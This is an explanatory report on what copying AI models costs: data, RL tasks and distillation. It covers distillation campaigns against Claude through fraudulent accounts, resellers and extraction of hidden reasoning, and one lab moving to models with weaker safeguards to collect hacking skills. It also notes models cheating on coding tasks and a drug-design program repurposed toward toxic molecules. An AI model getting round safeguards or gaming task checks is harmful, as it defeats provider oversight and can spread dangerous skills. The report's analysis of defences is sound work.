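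Those groups now have legal alternatives. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, and two 7-billion-parameter models trained on it, one of them on 2 trillion tokens. In *Common Corpus*, Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues (2025) assembled another 2 trillion tokens of uncopyrighted or openly licensed text, and found that two small models trained on them performed about as well as others of their size. Two trillion tokens is nearly seven times what GPT-3 was trained on, but about a seventh of what DeepSeek-V3 was trained on. So a team that wants to avoid copyright disputes has enough text for a model like GPT-3, but might struggle to find enough for a frontier model.

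### Examples from human experts

Post-training data are harder to find on the web, so developers pay people to write and grade them. Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor are among the companies that recruit these people and manage their work. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 percent of it from AI model developers, according to Zhidongxi (2026), a Chinese technology site citing The Information. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to its contractors, who include doctors, lawyers and researchers with doctorates.

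Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs* compares the main labelling companies' combined 2024 revenue with the estimated compute cost of the final training runs for six leading models released that year, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. The labelling revenue was about 3.1 times as large.

But the revenue pays for much more than the data in six models. It also covers data for experiments, testing, and models that were never released, and some of it comes from customers such as Google, which made none of the six. The compute figure leaves out all experiments. Denain and Wu estimated that final runs took 10 to 23 percent of research compute at three companies. If that were also true of these six models, counting all the research compute would lower the ratio from 3.1 to between 0.3 and 0.7, which would mean data cost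 less than compute.

Scale AI's 2024 revenue is also uncertain. Zhu and Kang quote a Bloomberg report that it was about $870 million, while *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) puts it above $1.4 billion.

Zhu and Kang also looked at two models whose developers had published the amount of data and the compute cost. SkyRL-SQL turns questions into database queries, and MiniMax-M1 is a general reasoning model. The last column of the table shows the most each example could cost before the data cost more than the compute.

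| Model | Training examples | Compute | Data at $100 per example | Break-even price per example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkyRL-SQL | 600 | $360 | $60,000 | $0.60 |
| MiniMax-M1 | 140,000 | $500,000 | $14 million | $3.57 |

The $100 price is an assumption, and nobody is known to have paid either data bill. The compute figures cover only reinforcement learning, because both teams started from a pretrained model. Still, as Zhu and Kang point out, the data would cost more than the compute even if their price were ten times too high. No expert will write and check a database problem for 60 cents. A team that needs people to write its examples and can download a good starting model will probably spend more on data than on compute.

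### Tasks with automatic checks

Reinforcement learning needs tasks that a computer can grade. A supplier can turn an old software bug into such a task by saving the project as it was before a programmer fixed the bug, asking the model to fix it, and running the project's tests to check the fix.

The hard part is stopping the model from cheating. For example, if the project's later versions are still among the files, the model may find the programmer's fix and copy it. The 18 people in the industry whom Barber and Denain interviewed for Epoch AI consistently named resistance to cheating as the most important mark of quality. A task must also be neither too easy nor too hard, because the model learns by comparing better attempts with worse ones. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2 or 3 percent of its attempts.

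Mistakes are common even in well-known datasets. OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of coding tasks, and a check of 138 of its tasks found serious problems in 59.4 percent of them, according to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a report on the Chinese data industry.

Most of Barber and Denain's interviewees who discussed prices said a task costs $200 to $2,000, though rare ones reach $20,000. A task may also need a copy of a website or program for the model to practise on. A simple copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a convincing copy of Slack, the office chat program, can cost about $300,000. OpenAI has bought hundreds of the simple copies, according to Kourabi and Patel, which would cost at least several million dollars in total.

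Tasks are expensive, but leading laboratories spend even more on compute to train on them. Mechanize, a company that builds environments, estimates that reinforcement learning uses about $2,400 of compute per task. Training SkyRL-SQL used 60 cents of compute per example. The ratio of data cost to compute cost therefore depends heavily on how long a developer trains on each task. Zhu and Kang's two examples can't establish that ratio for leading laboratories.

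The Information reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. Barber and Denain compare this with OpenAI's projected $19 billion of research compute in 2026. Anthropic is smaller, but its compute bill for the first half of 2026 was $8.9 billion, so environments are a modest expense for the company.

Renting the compute for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $190 million, about a fifth of $1 billion. Someone copying a single model would probably need to spend far less than $1 billion on environments, because Anthropic would use its environments for many experiments and several models. But a copier who had to commission every task could easily spend as much on data as on the final run.

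### Data made by machines

Developers can produce some tasks automatically. SWE-rebench, a collection of coding tasks, started with 450,000 proposed code changes from public GitHub projects. A language model worked out how to install each project, and a program ran the project's tests before and after the change. SWE-rebench kept a task only if a test failed before the change and passed afterwards, and the change broke nothing else. After all the filters, 21,336 tasks remained, fewer than 5 percent. Another method, SWE-smith, adds bugs to working software and keeps those that make a test fail.

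Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks drawn from GitHub. Commissioning that many at $200 to $2,000 each would have cost between $5 million and $49 million. But creating coding tasks is unusually easy to automate because public software often comes with tests. Accounting, for example, has no public collection of thousands of tax returns with a program that checks whether an accountant completed them correctly.

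Language models can also write the examples. To teach Olmo 3 to use tools such as web search, the Allen Institute used OpenAI's models to produce about 229,000 worked examples. At Zhu and Kang's figure of $100 each, these would have cost $23 million. In 200,000 of them, a model also invented the user's request and the tool's responses. These examples were easier to produce in large numbers, but only 24 percent required several steps with the tools, compared with 76 percent of the examples that used a real search engine.

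Synthetic data reduce costs most where a cheap check can reject bad examples or where a model can imitate a stronger one, which is a form of distillation. They help less with professional work that neither a program nor an existing model can grade reliably. Some companies are trying to have models write the grading criteria too, but the leading laboratories still mostly buy human-made data, according to Kourabi and Patel.

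### Who can get the data

Almost any group that can afford the compute for pretraining can now get the text too. The need for post-training data is also a weak barrier to a group that wants a model to have only one narrow skill. A fraud gang could pay $60,000 for 600 examples, and it could write example phishing messages itself for free.

Data are a more serious barrier for a newcomer that wants to match a frontier model across law, medicine, finance and office work. The newcomer would need tens of thousands of good tasks, and people who can tell good tasks from bad ones. Interviewees told Barber and Denain that finding experts is easier than managing them and checking their work. Some data are also not for sale. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, can train models on records of how people use the tool, and Google can see how hundreds of millions of people use its document and spreadsheet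 software.

A well-funded rival can buy much of the rest, often from the same suppliers. Exclusive rights to a task cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive rights, so a supplier may sell the same task to several laboratories. The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American labelling companies, according to a Forbes report cited in EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* (2026). Kourabi and Patel believe that Surge sells to Moonshot and Z.ai, and that environments bought this way did a lot to improve the two laboratories' models. Osawa's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows* reports that Mercor plans to open an Asian office in 2027 and is looking for Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that developers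 of open models also use the company's services.

Chinese suppliers are growing too. Huxiu reports prices of 1,000 to 3,000 yuan (about $150 to $440) for a single record of someone using a piece of software. Suppliers can also lose data. Meta suspended its work with Mercor after Mercor had a four-terabyte data breach.

When copying a model does require human experts, data may stay expensive for longer than compute, because experts' wages don't fall as chips improve. Suppose a model takes $5 million of compute and $5 million of expert-written data to copy. If compute costs fall 2.5-fold a year, the compute will cost $800,000 after two years, but the data could still cost $5 million. A group with $1 million could then afford the compute but not the data. It would no longer need to buy the data if someone published a good enough dataset, as the Allen Institute did with its examples of tool use.

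## Distillation, or training on another model's outputs

A developer that needs expert answers to train a model can pay experts to write them, or it can ask another company's model the same questions and save its answers. Training a model on the saved answers is called distillation. The model that supplies the answers is called the teacher, and the model trained on them is called the student.

Anyone with an account can buy training examples from a commercial model, even if the company keeps the model's weights secret. If a developer needed 50,000 worked examples, experts charging $100 per example would cost $5 million. A model that generated 20,000 tokens per example, at $25 per million tokens, would cost $25,000.

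### Learning from probabilities and from text

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean of Google named the technique in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). They wanted to turn a large, slow model (the "teacher") into a small one (the "student") that took less compute to run, and they noticed that the probabilities a teacher gives to wrong answers are informative. An image classifier given a picture of a BMW will assign "garbage truck" a small probability and "carrot" a far smaller one. The student can learn from these probabilities that cars look more like trucks than like vegetables, which it couldn't learn from the label "BMW" alone.

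The probabilities of wrong answers are often too small to affect training, so Hinton and his colleagues flattened them first:

probability of answer i = exp(zᵢ/T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here z is the raw score the teacher gives each answer, and T is a setting called the temperature. If the teacher scores car, truck and carrot at 5, 3 and 0, an ordinary temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 88, 12 and 0.6 percent. A temperature of 3 gives 59, 30 and 11 percent. The student trains to match these flatter probabilities.

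A small network trained in the usual way to recognize handwritten digits made 146 errors on the test set. The same network made 74 errors when it learned from a larger teacher network, which made 67. In a speech-recognition experiment, training on a teacher's probabilities recovered most of the accuracy lost by using less data. A student that saw only 3 percent of the training data reached 57.0 percent accuracy with the teacher's probabilities and 44.5 percent with ordinary labels, compared with 58.9 percent for a model trained on all the data.

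A language model makes this kind of choice at every token, among tens of thousands of possibilities. Anyone with the teacher's weights can see all the probabilities. A customer of a commercial service sees the text and, at most, the probabilities of the few most likely tokens, so the customer trains the student on the teacher's text as if a person had written it. Nathan Lambert, who helped build Olmo 3, points out in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that Hinton's method is impossible through an API, and that "synthetic data" would be a better name for what people now call distillation.

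Access to the probabilities can save a lot of compute. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares two ways of improving a model with 8 billion parameters. The model had already learned from larger Qwen models' text and scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a set of 30 problems from a difficult American school mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent and took 17,920 GPU-hours. When the model instead wrote its own attempts and trained to match a larger model's probabilities at each token, it reached 74.4 percent in about 1,800 GPU-hours. Outsiders can't use the second method to distill a model whose weights are secret, so withholding weights still makes distillation harder.

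Both kinds of distillation save the student's developer the wages of people who would otherwise write or grade answers. They also save some exploration, because the developer doesn't have to work out how the teacher learned to produce good answers. But the student must already be a capable model to learn much from the teacher's answers, and somebody has to pay for its pretraining.

### Cheap imitation in 2023

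In March 2023 a group at Stanford University released Alpaca, which made distillation look cheap. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues started with 175 human-written sample tasks and spent less than $500 having one of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models expand them into 52,000 instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA language models on this data, which took three hours on eight A100s and cost less than $100.

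Five of the students who built Alpaca compared its answers with the teacher's without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's 90 times and the teacher's 89. But the $600 didn't cover pretraining that version of LLaMA, which took Meta 82,432 GPU-hours, over 3,000 times as many as the Stanford group used to fine-tune it.

In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested whether such students matched their teachers. They fine-tuned models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on different amounts of ChatGPT's output, up to 150 million tokens. Crowd workers rated about 70 percent of the students' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and reasoning, the students closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT. They had learned its confident, well-organised style, which made their mistakes harder for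 the crowd workers to spot.

One of the tests used factual questions of the kind people type into a search engine. The 13-billion-parameter model answered 20 percent correctly before imitation training, 15 percent after training on a broad mixture of ChatGPT conversations, and 27 percent when trained instead on 6,000 ChatGPT answers to questions of the same type. ChatGPT answered 31 percent correctly. Imitation could therefore teach a narrow skill but not general ability. Gudibande and colleagues found that a larger base model helped more than extra imitation data, and advised developers of open models to work on better base models.

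### Copying the reasoning in 2025

By 2025, the teachers included reasoning models, which companies had begun selling. These models write out a long chain of intermediate steps, often called a reasoning trace, before they answer, and a student model can train on the whole trace.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues did this with very few examples in *s1: Simple test-time scaling* (2025). They gathered about 59,000 questions, mostly in mathematics and science, and had one of Google's Gemini models write a reasoning trace for each. They then picked 1,000 that were well formatted, difficult and varied, and used them to fine-tune Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The table shows the model's AIME 2024 scores after training on different selections, along with the cost of renting the GPUs at $2.74 per GPU-hour.

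| Training examples | H100-hours | Rental cost | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | $0 | 27% |
| 1,000 chosen at random | about 7 | $19 | 37% |
| 1,000 chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 7 | $19 | 50% |
| All 59,000 | 394 | $1,080 | 53% |

Each AIME problem counts for more than three percentage points, so the last two rows differ by only one problem. Training on the carefully selected traces gave nearly the same result with about a fiftieth of the compute. The $19 doesn't include collecting all 59,000 traces, which the researchers had to do before they could choose among them.

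*DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger experiment, in which DeepSeek trained six small open-weight models on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from its own model, R1. The student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, close to R1's 79.8 percent. For a model of this size, training on R1's reasoning worked much better than reinforcement learning without a teacher. The same Qwen base model scored 47.0 percent after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

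Anthropic has since measured how much the full reasoning adds. According to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a report on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, a student trained on the complete reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4 percent on the coding test SWE-bench Verified, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8 percent. The figures don't include the student's score before training, so they don't show how much it gained from distillation overall. The test also contains many faulty tasks. Still, the student trained on summaries scored less than nine points lower, so summaries are useful to a copier too.

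### Why the results improved

The 2023 and 2025 experiments gave opposite impressions of distillation, partly because the teachers' outputs differed. A ChatGPT answer from 2023 usually gave a conclusion and a short explanation, so a student model could copy its tone without learning how to reach the conclusion. The reasoning traces used in 2025 show the attempts, checks and corrections that led to an answer, so imitating them means practising the method.

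The students also had better pretraining. Meta trained the LLaMA models that Gudibande and colleagues used on about 1 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 on up to 18 trillion, including a lot of mathematics and code. Muennighoff and colleagues suspected that their student's pretraining data had already included plenty of reasoning, and that the 1,000 examples only brought out abilities it already had.

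DeepSeek's results support this explanation. The company trained six student models on the same examples, but their AIME scores ranged from 28.9 percent for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6 percent for a Qwen model with 32 billion. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters scored 70.0 percent, slightly below the larger of those two Qwen models, so the content of pretraining probably mattered as well as the amount of compute.

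The studies also had different aims. Gudibande and colleagues asked whether a student could match ChatGPT on tasks in general, while the 2025 experiments concentrated on mathematics, science and code, where answers are easy to check and a narrow improvement counts as success. The 2025 students' factual knowledge may have improved much less. No published experiment has trained a 2023 base model on the 2025 reasoning traces while changing nothing else, so it's hard to know how much each difference contributed.

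Distillation is also less useful for reinforcement learning, the last stage of training a frontier model. Most of the compute in this stage goes into generating the model's own attempts at tasks, and as Lambert explains in Interconnects, another model's attempts can't replace them. A laboratory can use a teacher model to write tasks or grade answers, but it needs its own chips to run the training.

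### Campaigns against commercial models

Most distillation is routine, as when developers make smaller versions of their own models. Interconnects' *The distillation panic* reports that NVIDIA distilled much of its Nemotron family from Chinese open-weight models and that Elon Musk's xAI distilled from OpenAI's models. Disputes concern companies that collect outputs from a competitor whose terms forbid it, which Toner (2026) described in Senate testimony as a contractual violation.

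OpenAI complained to a US House committee in February 2026 about DeepSeek's "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, so the companies went through resellers.

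Most of the requests were about programming and using software tools, which were among Claude's strongest skills. Some were for Claude to grade answers, so that the grades could guide another model's reinforcement learning. Anthropic watched MiniMax's campaign while MiniMax was still training its model. When Anthropic released a new version of Claude, MiniMax switched nearly half its requests to that version within 24 hours.

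Anthropic identified the companies from network addresses, payment patterns, and account details that matched the public profiles of some of their staff. Other companies had seen the same users on their own services. Outsiders can't check most of this evidence, and Anthropic has an interest in how people interpret it. Anthropic supports restrictions on chip exports to China, and argued in the same announcement that China's progress owes a lot to distillation and so doesn't show that the restrictions have failed.

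By September the numbers were much larger. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories and gave counts for five of them:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
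| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

The other two were SenseTime and MiniMax. SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude. Anthropic believes that MiniMax set up a reselling business through a shell company to record customers' conversations with the American models.

Anthropic also found that Moonshot and DeepSeek had been passing some of their customers' requests to Claude. The customers thought they were using a Kimi or DeepSeek model but received Claude's answers, and the companies kept some of the exchanges for training. These exchanges gave the companies realistic questions as well as good answers. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. Relaying requests also sent private material to Anthropic, including working passwords for a Russian government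 database.

The number of exchanges shows that the companies valued Claude's output highly, but it is a poor measure of how much that output improved their models. Some of Moonshot's and DeepSeek's exchanges served customers. Zhipu used most of its requests to tidy up reasoning it had already collected, and Alibaba also had Claude help with its research and training software.

### The American advisory

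On 8 September 2026, two days before Anthropic's report, the US National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI made a broader accusation against six Chinese companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. According to the agencies' Joint Cybersecurity Advisory (2026), distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

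The agencies inferred this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They put the scale at billions of tokens over millions of requests, but did not estimate how much worse the Chinese models would have been without that data. To show that distillation was the core, they would have needed something like DeepSeek's comparison, which trained the same base model with and without a teacher. Intelligence agencies may have evidence they can't publish, but the advisory itself supports only the claim that the companies distilled a great deal, not that they depended on it.

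Some of the details are also inconsistent. The agencies allege that DeepSeek distilled twelve American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the twelve models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7 in February 2025, GPT-5 in August and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also came out after the period in which the agencies say the distillation took place.

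DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and continued the V3 line with V3.1 and V3.2. If the agencies meant the later versions, most of the twelve listed models could have been used to help train them. But the agencies describe R1 as the model released in early 2025, and only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to help train that version.

The list for Moonshot also has problems. It includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI offers for free, and counts one Google image model twice, under its official name and its nickname, Nano Banana. The agencies also state that Moonshot took a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic itself reported only one distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos models, an attempt on Fable by Zhipu. Three American companies had reported similar activity, so these problems don't disprove the central accusation, but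 they do make the advisory a weak source on which models were trained on which others' outputs.

The agencies also called DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the distilled data. The figure covers only chip rental, so it would omit any data DeepSeek bought, but such data probably cost little. OpenAI charged $10 per million tokens of GPT-4o's output in late 2024, so ten billion tokens would have cost $100,000, less than 2 percent of $5.6 million.

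The agencies have a stronger point if they mean the money OpenAI had spent to make GPT-4o good enough to imitate. DeepSeek's bill would then understate the cost of developing such a model from scratch. But a copier doesn't have to start from scratch, so if DeepSeek did use outputs from another company's model, that makes $5.6 million a better guide to the cost of copying, provided the copier can get such outputs too.

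### Replies and independent estimates

China's commerce ministry rejected the American accusations as "groundless and legally unsound", as translated in EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026). The original phrase in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026), 于事无凭，于法无据, roughly means "without basis in fact or in law". China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's report, according to the Reuters story in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026).

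DeepSeek had answered an earlier version of the accusation in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Its researchers told the journal's reviewers that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that some of the web pages used to pretrain V3 contained many answers written by those models, but said they had not included these answers on purpose. That explanation is plausible, because anyone who collects web text now also collects a lot of AI writing, but it doesn't address Anthropic's evidence about DeepSeek's behaviour in 2026.

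Lambert made one of the few independent estimates of how much the campaigns mattered. He assumed in Interconnects that each exchange in Anthropic's February announcement contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, which gives 150 to 400 billion tokens in total. MiniMax and Moonshot collected nearly all of them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set, by comparison, had about 20 billion. At $25 per million tokens, collecting all the exchanges would cost $4 million to $10 million, far less than a $190 million training run.

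He concluded that the data could meaningfully improve a model's post-training, but he wouldn't call it a crucial factor in the Chinese laboratories' abilities. He regarded DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible. He added that using a teacher model's answers to improve a student model is difficult, and that some teachers unexpectedly make the student worse. He also thought that Chinese laboratories used American models partly as a substitute for chips. They have money but can't buy enough GPUs, and paying for another company's model amounts to renting its compute.

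Lambert wrote before the summer campaigns. DeepSeek's July exchanges alone were about 80 times its February total. If the 190 million exchanges in the table were as long as he assumed, they would contain between 2 and 5 trillion tokens, compared with the 14.8 trillion DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. Many of the exchanges never became training data, so the number of tokens used for training was smaller. Even so, his judgement that distillation was useful but not crucial is less well supported for models released in late 2026 than for those current when he made it.

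SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an analysis by a Washington think tank that takes the threat seriously, notes that a narrowing gap in benchmark scores can't show whether Chinese engineering or distillation is responsible. It also describes Anthropic's counts as allegations that nobody has independently verified. An article in Just Security reached the cautious and more defensible conclusion that China's efficiency gains "did not rest on engineering alone".

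There is also strong evidence that Chinese laboratories' own engineering contributed to their results. They have published methods that others use, and they pretrain large models themselves. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* observes that they also need chips to distil at this scale, since they have to train the student and process what they collect. Distillation has probably saved them months of work and a good deal of money on post-training, particularly for coding agents, but it can't explain how they built base models capable of learning from Claude.

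### Countermeasures

A provider can try to keep copiers out, give them less useful text, or make the text harmful to a student.

A provider has to recognise companies that are distilling its model before it can block them. A single request for help with data analysis looks innocent, but tens of thousands of similar requests from hundreds of linked accounts look suspicious. Anthropic looks for such patterns, asks suspicious customers to prove their identity, and shares what it learns with other companies. The companies it has blocked have come back through new accounts and different resellers. They can also buy other people's conversations with the model. Martindale called this route the elusive one, because the provider may see nothing unusual.

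Hiding a model's reasoning makes its outputs less useful for distillation. Claude now gives customers a summary of its reasoning, and the full version leaves Anthropic's computers only in encrypted form. Several laboratories still found ways to extract the full reasoning. Anthropic responded by adding software that detects such attempts and restricting changes to a conversation after Claude has reasoned about it. Some ordinary programs also change earlier parts of a conversation, for example to shorten it, so Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains how developers can adapt.

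Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimated in October that the new measures had cut the data that copiers harvest by 90 to 99 percent. The estimate comes from the company that built the defences, and it can't include copying that the company failed to notice. Anthropic reportedly turned away trillions of tokens of paying traffic, revenue that a competitor without such measures would keep. Its detectors also reportedly blocked up to one in a thousand legitimate requests by mistake.

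*Antidistillation Sampling* (2025) describes a way to change how a teacher model selects its words so that its answers remain mostly correct but a student model trained on them does worse. In results one of the researchers presented in a talk, the teacher still solved 80 percent of the mathematics problems, while the student's accuracy fell from 62 to about 45 percent. The altered reasoning sometimes contained odd fragments, such as computer code in a problem about pocket money, and the speaker expected that a copier could filter these out.

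The three agencies similarly recommended that providers subtly alter responses when they suspect distillation. If a provider suspected the wrong customer, it would be selling that customer worse answers without telling anyone.

### Serving a model while withholding its weights

Developers who sell access to a model lose part of the advantage they get from withholding its weights. Copiers get training examples that would have cost them far more to commission, and they learn which abilities are worth training for. They don't get the base model, the original model's full output probabilities or its breadth of knowledge.

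Suppose copying a model takes $50 million of compute and $50 million of expert-written data. A company with $10 million can't afford the data, however far the price of compute falls. If it can collect a good enough substitute from a publicly available model's outputs for $5 million, it has $5 million left for compute and only has to wait until the compute costs that much. If the price of compute falls 2.5-fold each year, that takes two and a half years. If someone has already published a suitable base model, the company doesn't have to wait.

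A criminal group could in principle do the same on a small scale, since fine-tuning an open-weight model on a thousand examples costs about $19 in compute. The teacher would refuse to write many of the examples such a group wanted, which gives some protection. But Anthropic found in experiments that a student can become better at dangerous biology or hacking from exchanges that hardly mention either, because general reasoning carries over. *Issue Brief* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, points out that the teacher's refusals may not carry over. The loss of refusals matters most if a laboratory then publishes the student's weights.

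OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November 2026, names hacking as an area where a provider needs to protect the exact reasoning. Zhipu's campaign suggests that such protection can work for one model without keeping the skill scarce. Zhipu tried to collect hacking skills from Claude Fable, gave up because of its safeguards, and switched to an older Claude model and another American company's best model, whose safeguards it considered weaker.

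Anthropic saw no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which it had not opened to the public. Restricting who can use a model therefore appears to protect its data much better than restricting who can download it.

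## Hazardous results that need little compute

Hazardous results that need little compute are a difficult case for the advice that researchers should show restraint only with results that need a lot. The harm from these results doesn't depend on a large training run. The model may be small, or it may be a minor change to a large model that anyone can download. Sometimes the hazardous result is the discovery that a familiar program can do something nobody had tried to make it do. The resources needed to copy such results delay few misusers, so the public needs some other protection.

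### A drug-design program turned towards toxicity

In 2020 the organisers of a Swiss government conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a North Carolina company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, to speak about how someone might misuse AI for drug discovery. Ekins, the company's chief executive, reproduces part of the resulting paper in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery*. He and his colleagues had spent decades using computers to design medicines, and they wrote that the thought of misuse "had never previously struck us".

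The company's program, MegaSyn, proposes new molecules and uses other models to predict how each one would act in the body. It normally avoids molecules that look toxic. For the conference, Fabio Urbina, a scientist at the company, and his colleagues made it favour toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. They included the nerve agent VX, several other known chemical weapons, and new molecules that the models predicted would be more toxic than any of those weapons.

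Urbina, Ekins and two specialists in weapons control published a short account in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. It mentions only an in-house server, but Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons* reports that the computer was a 2015 Mac. The run cost almost nothing on either machine. The six-hour figure excludes the years the company had spent building MegaSyn and its toxicity models. Someone starting from scratch would need much longer, mostly for programming and chemistry rather than computing.

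Keeping MegaSyn private did little to prevent copying. Its training molecules came from a public database, and the program was built on open-source software and resembled free tools. A chemist who could program might have assembled a substitute without seeing the original. The paper says the researchers could erase the molecules they had generated but not the knowledge of how to recreate them.

The authors withheld the details of their approach from readers, though the journal's reviewers saw them. Ekins said that Spiez Laboratory, the Swiss institute that ran the conference, approved the draft before the company submitted it. The editor and reviewers then made further cuts. The researchers also did not narrow down the list of molecules by computer or test any of them, and the bioethicist Paul Root Wolpe told Scientific American that stopping there was the right decision.

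These omissions would have slowed readers who knew little about drug-design software, but they would have done much less to stop an expert, because the paper stated its central idea openly.

### Naming a substance and making it

Several critics replied that the experiment had produced a list of names and no weapons. Chris Bassil's Asimov Press essay *AI Offers Poisons, People Make Decisions* points out that drug developers also have to find raw materials, keep a substance stable and manufacture it, with regulators watching each step. These obstacles help explain why AI alone has not produced miracle medicines, and Bassil expects them to hinder poisoners too. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons programmes at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past programmes had repeatedly found that "what seems possible theoretically may not be possible in practice".

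The epidemiologist Chris von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, called the fear of AI-designed chemical weapons unreasonable and remarked that the world already has enough such weapons. A list of untested nerve agents would add little for a group able to manufacture them, since it could already make a known one, and a group without that ability could not use the list.

Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University disagreed in Scientific American. She thought that generating so many candidates so quickly could still speed up the development of a weapon. That seems most likely for a state programme that already has laboratories and chemists, who could probably have had the same idea.

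There is better evidence from biology on how much the physical work matters. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews a randomised study in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks, some with help from mid-2025 chatbots. The chatbots did not significantly improve their success, although novices who had them got somewhat further. In a separate study of tasks done entirely on a computer, novices with chatbots were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. The review also cites an argument that such studies overstate the importance of hands-on skill, and the chatbots in the laboratory study are now well behind the best models. Still, making a dangerous molecule requires materials and laboratory skill, which protects people even when designing one takes little compute.

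### Faces, voices and photographs

Making a harmful fake video requires no laboratory work, and face-swapping tools have been cheap and public from the beginning. *The Creation and Detection of Deepfakes* (2020) traces many of them to a neural network that a Reddit user published. *Deepfake Videos in the Wild* (2021) dates the open-source tool FaceSwap to 2017 and DeepFaceLab, which was based on it, to 2018. Once hobbyists had released working code, academic researchers could no longer keep the idea secret.

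Newer tools start from general image generators. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models made to depict particular real people, which users had downloaded nearly 15 million times since November 2022. Of about 2,000 examined more closely, 96 percent depicted women, and many appeared to be meant for sexual images. Online guides and the models' own descriptions suggest that making one can take as few as 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a good home computer. Hawkins and colleagues did not test this, for ethical reasons, but the number of models supports the claim.

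Voice cloning spread in a similar way. In 2018 researchers at Google described a system that could imitate a person's voice from a few seconds of speech. They did not release the code, but by the following year Corentin Jemine, a master's student at the University of Liège, had reimplemented the system and published his code and trained weights. When OpenAI announced its cloning model Voice Engine in 2024, it gave access to only a few partners. This limited the use of one good tool but did not make voice cloning scarce, because free alternatives already existed.

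In 2017 Yilun Wang and Michal Kosinski of Stanford University reported that a computer could guess people's sexual orientation from photographs. They used about 35,000 pictures from a dating website. When the program compared one photograph of a gay man with one of a heterosexual man, it picked out the gay man 81 percent of the time. For women the figure was 71 percent. People doing the same task were right 61 percent of the time for men and 54 percent for women.

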